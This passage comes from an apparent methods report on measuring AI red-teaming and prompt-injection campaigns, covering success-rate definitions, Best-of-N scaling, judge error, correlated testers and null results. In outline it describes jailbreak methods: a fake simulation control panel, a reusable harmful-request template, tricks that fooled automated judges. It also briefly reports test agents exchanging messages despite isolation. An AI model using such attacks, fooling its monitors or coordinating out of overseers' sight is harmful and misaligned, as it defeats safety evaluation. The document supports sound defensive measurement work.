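Labels often don't make clear which measure researchers used. Chouldechova and colleagues found the term "Top-1" attached to two different calculations. In one, a request counts as broken if any of several attacks works on it. In the other, researchers calculate a separate rate for each attack and report the highest. If two attacks each break a different half of the requests, the first calculation gives 100% and the second gives 50%. Reporting the best attack's rate on the same requests used to choose it also tends to overstate how well it would do on new ones, because it probably did best partly by luck.

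### Chats, submissions and scenarios

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, each try was called a chat and each request for a formal judgement was called a submission. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the 271,588 chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* uses chats as the denominator, which includes failed attacks that participants didn't submit. But a successful attack also counts as a failure if the participant didn't notice it or didn't submit it, and the rate falls if participants send many quick exploratory messages. Exploratory messages don't lower the rate per submission, but, like the acceptance rate at DEF CON, that rate depends heavily on how well participants recognised their own successes.

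The organisers also counted the scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. Separately, they collected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them again on every model. The table compares the results for the models with the highest and lowest success rates per chat.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes as a share of chats | 8.5% | 0.5% |
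| Scenarios with at least one success | 37 of 37 (100%) | 13 of 37 (35%) |
| Success rate of the collected attacks | 45% | 2.5% |

Gemini's rate is 17 times Claude's per chat but only about three times Claude's per scenario. The scenario measure can't exceed 100%, and it rises as people make more attempts, so it compares models fairly only if they have faced similar numbers of attacks. The ranking also depends on the measure. Gemini had the highest rate per chat, but Qwen3 VL 235B and Nova 1 Premier had higher rates than Gemini against the collected attacks, at 53% and 51%. Rates in the third row are much higher than in the first because every attack in the collection had already worked on at least one model.

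In the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Dividing the successes by the attempts gives about 3.4%, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an overall rate of 12.7%. The organisers defined the rate per user session, and a session may contain several attempts. The two figures would agree if participants averaged between three and four attempts per session, though the organisers may also have averaged the rates in a way that changed the total. The overall rate also combines indirect prompt injections, which succeeded 27.1% of the time, with attacks typed directly into the chat, which succeeded 5.7% of the time.

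The organisers also published success rates for 1, 10 and 100 queries. They drew these queries from a collection of 4,700 successful attacks by participants, which they had selected using a stricter judge. With one query per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models did so in nearly all of them. These rates describe an attacker who starts with a library of proven attacks. This is a realistic threat, since people share attacks online, and the collection also worked on models that hadn't taken part in the contest. The rates don't measure how likely a newcomer is to succeed with a first attack invented from scratch.

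### Repeated attempts on unequal goals

Under the binomial model, *k* attempts at a goal all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a *p* of 40%, ten attempts are 99.4% likely to include a success.

The formula applies to one goal at a time, and it can give badly wrong results if analysts insert an average over many goals. Suppose that attempts succeed half the time on 2% of goals and never on the other 98%. The average chance of success per attempt is 1%, but after 100 attempts at every goal, testers would almost certainly have achieved all of the vulnerable 2% and none of the rest.

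| Attempts at each goal | Goals achieved if every goal has a 1% chance | Goals achieved if 2% of goals have a 50% chance and the rest have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 2% |

An analyst should apply the formula to each goal separately and then average the results. This average is never higher than the result of using the average *p* in the formula, because each extra attempt at an easy goal adds less than the one before. An organiser who has only a pooled rate of 1% can't tell whether persistent attackers would eventually achieve nearly every goal or almost none. To find out, the organiser needs separate results for each goal, with enough attempts at each to distinguish easy goals from hard ones.

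In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments, raising the temperature increased the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries, although the average chance of success for a single response barely changed over most of the range. Unequal goals also explain this result. At a low temperature, a model gives much the same response every time, so a prompt that fails once will probably keep failing. At a higher temperature, some prompts that had almost no chance of success gain a small one, while others become less likely to succeed. Many more prompts can then succeed at least once over repeated tries.

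#### Why published success curves flatten

Researchers have found a regular pattern when they make many attempts on a set of harmful prompts. In a method called Best-of-N jailbreaking, a program keeps sending altered versions of a prompt until one works. Hughes and colleagues, who introduced it, found that the average success rate across prompts after *k* attempts roughly followed

−log(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b)

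where *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and type of attack. Once the success rate is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of prompts that nobody has yet broken. That share therefore shrinks according to a power law. If *b* were 0.3, for example, it would take ten times as many attempts to halve the share.

This is much slower than the basic formula suggests. For a single prompt, the chance of having no success declines exponentially, shrinking by the same factor with every attempt. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used Hughes and colleagues' data on 159 harmful prompts and found that individual prompts did follow this exponential pattern. The average followed a power law because some prompts had extremely small chances of success. The easy prompts succeed early, and after that the curve depends more and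 more on the difficult ones.

Suppose that different prompts' chances of success on each attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected share of prompts that have not yet succeeded after *k* attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. If every prompt instead had a 50% chance, the average chance on the first attempt would be the same, but only 0.2% of prompts would be expected not to have succeeded after nine attempts.

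Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that a power law with exponent *b* appears if the distribution of success chances *p* is roughly proportional to p^(b − 1) when *p* is close to zero. Under mild assumptions, the reverse is also true. A small *b* means that many prompts are very difficult. One model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception, and the attack success rate against it rose faster than a power law. Every prompt broke that model within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of extremely difficult prompts to slow the rise.

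Given these results, testers could run a modest number of attempts and extend the curve to a much larger number, but the estimate depends on how they assume success chances vary across goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that they follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a theoretical model to derive a similar curve, which approaches 100% as a power law. However, a Beta distribution implies that every goal will be achieved eventually. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that it fitted poorly when many goals had not been achieved after 100 attempts, so the analysis had to add a group of goals with no chance of success.

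The two assumptions lead to very different forecasts. The curve levels off below 100% if some goals are impossible, but keeps rising if they are only very difficult. A hundred attempts at a goal can't show which is true, because if each had a one in 10,000 chance of success, all hundred would still fail 99% of the time.

#### Forecasting rare failures

Developers face a related problem when they have tested a system on a few thousand queries and are about to release it to millions of people. Suppose that one query in a thousand has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous response and the others have none. A test of 1,000 queries that includes one of these risky queries has only a 1% chance of revealing the problem. In 100,000 queries there would be about 100 risky ones, and the chance of at least one dangerous response would be 63%. More generally, if the queries have chances p₁ to pₙ, the probability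 of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict this kind of risk from small tests. They estimated each query's probability of producing the harmful behaviour, rather than recording only whether it succeeded or failed. They then used the ten highest probabilities to fit a trend in how the highest probability grows with the number of queries, and extended that trend to larger numbers. A test in which every query failed can still be informative, because a failed query that had a 1% chance of success is more worrying than one that had a one-in-a-billion chance.

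Forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 queries, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a serious risk from a negligible one, but if the forecast is 1%, the true risk could still be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Most of the experiments also measured a convenient substitute for real harm, such as the probability that the model would produce a particular sentence about making chlorine gas.

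The forecasts assume that the queries after release resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues generated both sets in the same way and studied attackers who don't adapt, whereas a human tester changes approach after a refusal. The organisers of a human campaign could still use part of the method by sending each saved attack to the system many times. In the Arena, the organisers judged each attack only once, and when they reran successful attacks on the same model, some failed. Repeated runs would show how often each attack works, including those that failed the first time.

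### Errors by the judge

So far, the calculations have assumed that the judge is always right. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what happens when it isn't. Let α be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. On average, the reported rate will be

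TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. On the first system, the judge counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. On the second, it counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe even though the two are equally vulnerable. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is the same for both systems.

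There is evidence that judges treat models differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another test, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge that used ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, which reversed the models' order.

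False positives do the most damage when real successes are rare. Suppose that the judge in the invented campaign accepts 90% of real successes and wrongly accepts 0.5% of failures. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a reported rate of 1%, this comes to 0.56%, or about 34 real successes in 6,000 attempts. The judge would have recorded about 30 of these as successes, along with about 30 failed attempts. If the false positive rate were 1%, the judge would record 60 successes on average even if no attack had worked. An accurate correction therefore requires an accurate estimate of the false positive rate, which evaluators need to measure on the same system and the same kinds of attack.

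Human testers can make a judge less accurate because they have a reason to look for its weaknesses. In the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, one scenario required an agent to speak French against its instructions. A participant got it to repeat "week-end", also a French word, 100 times, and the automated judge counted this as a success. Another scenario required the agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin. A participant told it that the insulin was ten times more concentrated than usual, so a price ten times higher would seem fair. The judge counted this as a success too, although the agent hadn't knowingly done anything wrong. A participant who finds such a trick can use it to produce many false successes.

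Participants in the challenge could ask a stronger model, and then a person, to reconsider a rejected submission, but they had no reason to appeal against a success they didn't deserve. Appeals therefore reduced the number of missed successes but not the number of false ones, which would tend to raise the reported rate.

An organiser can deal with false positives fairly easily by having people check every recorded success, which in the invented campaign means reading 60 conversations. Missed successes are harder to find. With the error rates above, the judge would have missed three or four real successes among 5,940 rejected attempts, and a random sample of 300 of those would probably contain none of them.

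## Are attempts independent when testers learn and share?

Even with a perfect judge, a campaign's success rate can be much less certain than it would be if the same number of attempts were independent. Attempts by the same tester tend to be similar. Testers also build on their own results and copy one another, and an attack that works on one model often works on others. An analyst can account for the similarity within each tester's attempts by widening the confidence interval. The other kinds of dependence can change the success rate itself, and widening the interval does little to correct that.

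| Source of dependence | Main effect on a model's success rate |
|---|---|
| One tester's attempts resemble each other | Widens the uncertainty |
| Testers build on their own results | Shifts the estimate, usually upwards, by an amount that depends on how long they continue |
| Testers copy one another | Shifts the estimate upwards and hides much of the uncertainty |
| The same attack works on several models | Shifts the estimate if people develop attacks on one model and reuse them on another |

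### Differences between testers

If a tester's first 20 attempts include several successes, her next 20 will probably succeed more often than those of a colleague who had none. Her attempts are therefore correlated, even if she learns nothing.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack language models and collected 38,961 attacks. The models are long out of date, but the workers' behaviour is still informative. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. The researchers also estimated each worker's effectiveness, using a program that scored the most harmful reply in each conversation, and found that some workers were much more effective than others.

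Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random, which made it less likely that one model would face most of the strong attackers. When they reanalysed the data to account for very prolific and very effective workers, their main comparisons between models barely changed. However, the overall success rate, about 35% by the workers' own ratings, mostly reflects the results of the 50 people who made most of the attempts.

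The 2025 security contest described in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* shows how strongly success on one task can predict success on another. The paper's figures imply that 123 of the 217 active teams solved all ten ordinary challenges, and that 72 of those 123 also solved the harder final one, compared with two of the other 94 teams.

Differences like these mainly add uncertainty if everyone makes the same number of attempts, but they also raise the pooled rate if stronger testers make more attempts. Suppose that ten testers succeed 5% of the time and make 500 attempts each, while 30 others never succeed and make 1,000 attempts between them. The pooled rate is 4.2%, but the average of the 40 testers' individual rates is only 1.25%. Public competitions can easily have this problem, because people who are doing well have more reason to keep playing. Organisers can avoid it by giving everyone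 the same number of attempts, as in the invented campaign.

### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which correlation within groups of attempts inflates the variance of an estimated rate. To derive it, we count each attempt as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the chance of success is *p*, one attempt has variance p(1 − p). Suppose each tester makes *m* attempts, and any two attempts by the same tester have correlation ρ.

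The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all the ordered pairs. A tester's attempts contribute *m* variances of p(1 − p). They also form m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the tester's number of successes is therefore

m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρ p(1 − p) = m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the testers don't affect one another, the variances of their totals simply add up. Dividing the grand total by the number of attempts, *n*, gives the success rate, which has a variance of

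p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is the ordinary binomial variance, and the part inside them is the design effect. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent attempts that would provide the same precision.

In the invented campaign, *m* is 150. With an assumed ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 149 × 0.05 = 8.45, so the 6,000 attempts carry about as much information as 710 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √8.45, or about 2.9. A rough 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of 1%, widens from 0.75–1.25% to 0.27–1.73%.

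| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6,000 | 0.75–1.25% |
| 0.01 | 2.49 | 2,410 | 0.60–1.40% |
| 0.05 | 8.45 | 710 | 0.27–1.73% |
| 0.10 | 15.9 | 377 | 0–2.00% |

A correlation as small as 0.05 can reflect large differences between testers. When those differences are the only source of correlation, ρ equals the variance of the testers' individual chances of success divided by p(1 − p). If seven of the 40 testers each had a chance of just under 6% per attempt and the other 33 had none, the overall success rate would be 1% and ρ would be about 0.05.

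If ρ were 1, each tester would either always succeed or always fail, and the effective sample size would be 40, one for each tester. That is also the maximum under Kaur's stricter way of counting trials.

An organiser with a complete log can estimate the design effect by dividing the observed variance in successes per tester by the variance expected if attempts were independent. Here, the variance would be about 1.5 with independent attempts and about 12.5 with a ρ of 0.05, and the ratio of the two is the design effect, apart from rounding. The estimate will be imprecise with only 40 testers, especially if a few people account for most of the successes. The organiser should also compare testers within the same harm category, because a category with unusually easy goals can make its testers look more skilled than they are.

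#### More testers or more attempts

By the same formula, hiring more people usually improves precision more than asking the same people to work longer. If the 40 testers made 300 attempts each, the total would double to 12,000, but the effective sample size would rise only from 710 to about 750. However many attempts they made, it could not exceed 40 divided by 0.05, or 800. Splitting the original 6,000 attempts among 80 testers would give an effective sample size of about 1,280.

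Spreading the attempts across 80 people, with 75 each, gives each person less time to become good at attacking the system. Their success rate may be more precise but describe less persistent attackers. If the threat model involves someone who works on the system for weeks, the organiser may reasonably choose fewer testers and accept a wider interval.

#### Unequal contributions

When testers make different numbers of attempts, the same derivation works with *m* replaced by

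(m₁² + m₂² + …) / n

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the testers' individual totals. This is larger than the ordinary average because prolific testers dominate the sum. In the data from Ganguli and colleagues, the average was 120 attacks per worker, but the replacement figure is about 500 even if one assumes that the 50 busiest workers contributed equally. With a ρ of 0.05, the design effect would be about 26 rather than 7.

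Effort in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was even more concentrated. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that the top 50 of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, which is an average of almost 4,800 chats each. Yet it reports a success rate of 4.82% against agents that used text-based tools, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow requires about 90,000 independent chats, so the calculation probably treated every chat as a separate trial.

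If those chats had a correlation of only 0.01 within each participant, and the people who dominated the whole competition also dominated them, the interval would run from about 4.3% to 5.4%, which is still fairly precise. But the organisers would need to estimate the correlation before anyone could rely on either interval.

Attempts can be grouped by template as well as by tester. Kaur applies the design effect to benchmarks with many prompts written from each template. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts. In a human campaign, attempts may share a tester, a goal and a template, so correcting for the tester alone can leave the interval too narrow.

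### Resampling testers and modelling their differences

The design effect is a quick correction that depends on an estimate of ρ, and the symmetric interval used above works poorly when successes are rare. Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into an exact binomial formula, because it isn't a real count of trials.

One alternative is to resample testers rather than individual attempts. An analyst draws 40 testers at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and includes all of a tester's attempts each time that tester is drawn. The analyst calculates the success rate, repeats the procedure several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

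If seven testers had found the 60 successes in roughly equal numbers, most of the resampled campaigns would include between 3 and 12 successful testers. The interval would be about 0.4% to 1.7%, which is lopsided, as it should be for a rare event, and can't fall below zero. Because the method keeps each tester's attempts together, it also allows for any learning within a tester's session without a mathematical model of it.

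In the invented campaign, the analyst should resample the five testers separately within each category, so that every resampled campaign covers all eight categories. But five people is a very small group to resample. If none of them is highly skilled, the resampled campaigns won't include a highly skilled tester either.

Another approach is to model each tester as having a different underlying chance of success. A beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for correlated prompts, assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution. A mixed model adds a separate effect for each tester and can include the category of harm or how many attempts the tester has already made. Ganguli and colleagues used a mixed model to estimate their workers' effectiveness.

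These models make better use of limited data because they treat each tester's record as an imprecise measure of their true success rate. A tester with two successes in ten attempts probably doesn't have a true rate of exactly 20%, so the model pulls the estimate towards the group average. The result depends on the analyst's assumptions about how skill varies, which are hard to check when most testers have no successes. With a few dozen testers, it makes sense to try both approaches and look closely at the data if the results differ.

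Both approaches assume that testers don't influence one another. They can account for one tester reusing a trick 50 times, but not for 20 testers learning it from the same message.

### Building on one's own results

A tester's success rate changes as she learns during a campaign. Her early attempts reflect a newcomer's skill and her later ones a more practised attacker's, so her overall rate depends on how many attempts she makes. Resampling whole testers gives a sensible interval for people who make 150 attempts under the same rules, but the rate and interval may not apply to someone making a first attempt.

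Repeating a successful attack can affect the measured success rate more than gradual improvement does. Suppose a tester fails 99 times and then finds a technique that works. If she uses it for her remaining 50 attempts and it works half the time, she will end with about 26 successes in 150 attempts, or 17%. With the same skill and the same system, she will have one success, or 0.7%, if the rules require her to move on to something new and nothing else works.

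Pay can encourage this kind of repetition. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers for each set of five conversations. Some workers wrote a template that asked for an insulting word for a particular group, starting with a particular letter, and changed the group and the letter each time. This let them complete more paid tasks without thinking much about each attack. The AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge also awarded part of its $171,800 prize pool for the total number of successes, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Other prizes rewarded speed and being the first to break a target.

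The Arena's organisers searched a collection of successful attacks for groups of nearly identical texts. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all written by one person, that presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. These attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Many of the successes in the collection therefore show how widely one idea works rather than how easily people find new ones.

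Testers also use their own results to decide what to attempt next. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, every team that solved at least ten challenges started the final one, but only about half of the other active teams did. The final challenge had a success rate of 44% among teams that started it and 34% among all active teams. The 44% figure partly reflects weaker teams choosing not to try. Assigning tasks to testers prevents this selection, but it stops them from following a promising lead.

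### Copying between testers

Copying can greatly change the success rate while making the result look more certain. Suppose 40 testers face a system with one weakness. Each has a 5% chance of discovering it alone, and anyone who knows about it succeeds in 10 of 150 attempts.

If the testers work in isolation, an average of two will discover the weakness, and the expected success rate is 0.33%. If they share everything immediately, there is an 87% chance that at least one person finds it. All 40 then succeed ten times each, and the rate is 6.7%. In the other 13% of cases, nobody finds it and the rate is zero. The expected rate with sharing is therefore 5.8%, more than 17 times the rate in isolation.

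Suppose an analyst resamples the testers from a campaign in which they shared the weakness. Every tester has exactly ten successes, so every resampled campaign has a rate of 6.7% and the interval has zero width. A model with tester effects would also find no differences between testers. But a different campaign with the same design could easily have found nothing. Both methods estimate chance variation by comparing testers, and once testers have shared their results, that comparison no longer shows how much the outcome could vary.

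The 6.7% can be a valid figure for attackers who share what they know, as many real attackers do, but it is far too high as an estimate of how often isolated attackers succeed. Even for attackers who share, the campaign has in effect observed only one group.

#### Detecting and removing copies

It is hard to tell how much participants in the Arena copied each other. The organisers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios. Four of the groups each came from a single person. The fifth contained 19 attacks from nine people, who may have copied one another or already known the same trick before the competition began. The difference matters because future attackers may also know the trick, but they won't have seen a message that one tester sent to another during the campaign.

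The organisers' check for exact duplicates missed reworded copies. It also compared texts only within the same model and scenario, so a participant could send one attack to 13 models and all 13 attempts would stay in the data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* acknowledges that some participants made many attempts with a single strategy. The organisers kept those attempts because they weren't sure how best to remove them.

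Their hesitation is understandable, since removing copies can introduce a new error. The 60 successes in the invented campaign came from 22 techniques. If an analyst kept one success for each technique and removed the other 38, the success rate would fall from 1% to 0.37%. But the analyst would have kept all the failed attempts, including those that used the same techniques. A fair method would have to group failures by technique too, which is much harder because there may be no record of what the tester was trying to do. It is simpler to report the raw rate alongside the number of distinct findings and how many people found each one independently.

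### Attacks that work on several models

Competitions with several targets create another kind of dependence, because an attack developed on one model may also work on the others. The Arena's reruns of successful attacks show how often this happens.

The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest attack success rate, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, a much easier target, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but almost never on Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks often failed when repeated even on the model they had first broken, so a transfer rate of 44% to 81% is high.

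*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a similar pattern from the 2025 competition. Attacks on the more resistant models tended to transfer well, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. One attack template, with a blank for almost any harmful request, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on each of Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B, three models from different developers.

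Attacks that break a resistant model may transfer well because they exploit something basic about how these systems follow instructions. Participants in the Arena could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* warns that this may exaggerate how well attacks transfer. For example, an attack recorded against Claude Opus 4.5 may have begun as an attack on an easier model and kept whatever made it work there. The organisers could test this by having a separate group develop attacks on each model, without access to the other models, and then trying each group's attacks on those other models.

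How transfer affects the statistics depends on the question. It can raise the success rate against a model that joins a competition late, as may have happened to OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Giving each participant the models in a random order would help, because each would then sometimes come first and sometimes last.

Transfer also makes results correlated across models. If a template one person discovers breaks nine models, it raises the success rate across the whole competition. An interval calculated as if the nine models' results were independent will be too narrow.

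For a comparison between two models, the same correlation can be useful. If A and B are the observed success rates, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

When testers send the same attacks to both models, the covariance between the two models' results is usually positive, which reduces the variance of the difference between them. Much of the luck in who found which attack affects both models and cancels out. However, if testers developed all the attacks on one model, that model will look worse than it should, so the set should include attacks developed on each model.

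Correlated weaknesses matter outside the competition too. Suppose a company uses a second model to check the work of the first, and an attack has a 10% chance of fooling each. If the failures were independent, both would fail 1% of the time. If exactly the same attacks fooled both, they would both fail 10% of the time, and the second model would add no protection.

### When to share and when to isolate

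The best argument for sharing is that it stops testers from wasting time on discoveries others have already made. If a technique takes 100 attempts to find on average, 40 isolated testers could make thousands of attempts to find it. If the first tester to find it told the others, the group would need only about 100 attempts in total and could use the rest to look for something new. Sharing also lets testers combine ideas, such as one tester's method for getting past a filter and another's for disguising a request.

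But when testers share a successful attack, they may all produce variations of it instead of looking for something new, particularly if each variation earns a reward. Isolated testers are more likely to start from different ideas. Isolation also lets the organiser see whether 20 people found a weakness separately or one person found it and told 19 others. A weakness that 20 people find separately is probably much easier for an attacker to discover, so the developer may want to fix it first.

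It can be difficult to keep testers isolated. Public competitors may talk on social media, and a vendor's testers may know each other from earlier jobs. Organisers can also break isolation by answering one person's question in a way that gives everyone a hint, or by publishing a leaderboard that shows which targets have been broken. Even automated testers may not stay separate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI test agents had exchanged messages.

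### Isolated work first, then pooled work

An organiser can get most of the benefit of both approaches by isolating testers first and letting them share later. The order matters because testers can't forget what they have seen.

Suppose the invented campaign isolates all 40 testers for their first 50 attempts. With ρ still at 0.05, the design effect for these 2,000 attempts is 3.45, so they give as much information as 580 independent attempts. Isolating everyone for all 150 attempts would raise that number only to 710. The organiser could therefore use the remaining 4,000 attempts for shared work and lose less than a fifth of the information about the success rate.

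The main drawback is that testers may still be learning during their first 50 attempts. To check this, the organiser could randomly choose ten testers to stay isolated throughout while the other 30 begin to share. If the ten improve greatly in their last 100 attempts, practice alone explains some of any rise in the success rate. Ten people provide only a rough comparison, but without them the organiser couldn't separate the effects of practice and sharing.

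Dividing the other 30 into six teams of five would also be better than putting them all in one group. If all 30 shared one channel, the organiser would see only one example of how sharing affects results, and it might depend heavily on a lucky discovery. With six teams that don't communicate with each other, the organiser can see how much the results vary. The analyst should then treat each team as the group in the calculation, because its members' attempts are no longer independent. With only six teams, the interval will still be wide. The overlap between the teams' findings can also help estimate how much remains undiscovered.

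Each team should include people from several of the original harm categories. If the organiser formed teams by category, a team's many successes might be due to either good teamwork or an easy category. After the teams finish, the organiser can bring everyone together for a final period devoted only to finding new weaknesses.

This design depends on good records of which techniques each tester saw. The organiser could give each shared technique an ID and log who discovered it, when each tester first opened its description and which later attempts used it. The log should also include briefings, hints and conversations with staff. An analyst can then compare a tester's success rate before and after seeing a technique, and count independent discoveries separately from copies.

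Some sharing will still go unlogged, so the organiser should look for similar attacks by different people during the isolated period. If two testers submit the same unusual wording a few minutes apart, someone should ask where it came from. The organiser should also decide before testing how to treat attempts a tester makes after being exposed to a leak. Excluding only the successful ones would make the success rate too low, so the organiser should usually end the tester's isolated period at the moment of exposure and move all later attempts, including failures, into the shared results.

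## What does a campaign that finds nothing show?

In the invented campaign, five testers made 750 attempts in one category of harm and none succeeded. The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources. A null result, in which all or part of a campaign records no success, is still evidence. How strong it is depends on the number of independent trials and on whether the same testers would have succeeded against a weaker system.

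### The upper bound after zero successes

Under the binomial model, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the *n*th root of both sides and rearranging gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. With 750 attempts, the bound is 0.40%.

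For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, which is again 0.40% for 750 attempts. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so taking logarithms of the first equation gives *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. Analysts who want the top of a two-sided 95% interval use 0.025 instead of 0.05 and get 0.49%, so they should say which version they are reporting.

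The calculation assumes that the organiser fixed the number of attempts in advance, rather than stopping after a run of unsuccessful attempts, and chose the category before seeing the results. If all eight categories had a true rate of 0.40%, the chance that at least one recorded no success would be 34%. An organiser who picks the empty category afterwards can allow for this by dividing the 5% by eight, which raises the bound to 0.67%.

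The same formula works with testers as the trials. None of the five testers succeeded, and 1 − 0.05^(1/5) is 45%. (The shortcut, which is inaccurate for so few trials, would give 60%.) The 45% is an upper bound on the share of similar testers who would succeed at least once if each made 150 attempts, while the 0.40% is an upper bound on the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The two figures are consistent, because someone who makes 150 independent attempts, each with a 0.40% chance of success, has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer needs the 0.40% when considering an attacker who gets only one try and the 45% when considering persistent attackers.

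The 0.40% bound also rests on a stronger assumption, that every attempt is independent, while the 45% bound assumes only that the testers are independent. Suppose that 30% of potential testers know a trick that works 5% of the time, and that nobody else ever succeeds. The true rate is then 1.5% per attempt, almost four times the 0.40% bound. But there is a 17% chance that none of the five testers knows the trick, in which case the campaign will almost certainly find nothing.

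A beta-binomial model can allow for such differences. With the correlation of 0.05 used earlier to calculate the design effect, the bound on the rate per attempt rises from 0.40% to about 1.4%. The analyst has to take the correlation from other categories, because a category with no successes gives no information about how testers differ.

#### Attempts that should not count as failures

The number of attempts should include only those whose outcome the judge could determine. *GreyZone* (2026), which describes a benchmark for attacks on AI agents, points out that a timeout or a failure to deliver the attack doesn't show that the agent resisted it. If 200 of the 750 attempts had timed out, the other 550 would give a bound of 0.54%.

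*Agentic Security* (2026) reports that testing software routinely records an attempt as a failed attack when the scoring program couldn't evaluate it, for instance because the model's provider had blocked the response. This does the most harm when the attack had worked. If the judge recognises 90% of successes, the bound in the invented category rises from 0.40% to 0.44%, and it rises to 0.89% if the software also loses half of the successes before the judge sees them.

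### How much a null result should change someone's mind

An upper bound shows which rates are compatible with the data. In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, asks instead how far a null result should shift someone's belief that a system is unsafe. The preprint compares two hypotheses. Under one, the harm rate is an unacceptable *p*. Under the other, it is half of that, which is acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. For a null result it is

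[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The new odds that the system is unsafe are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten.

If the 750 attempts in the empty category were independent, finding no harm would be strong evidence for a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.023, so someone who began with a 50% belief in the higher rate would end with about 2%. But for rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.69 and the same person would end with 41%, because 750 attempts would often find nothing at either rate, with probabilities of 47% and 69% respectively.

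Testing for rarer harms therefore requires many more trials. The table gives Kaur's figures for how many independent trials, all without a success, would support each conclusion.

| Conclusion | Harm rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds that the system is unsafe fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with this harm rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
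| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

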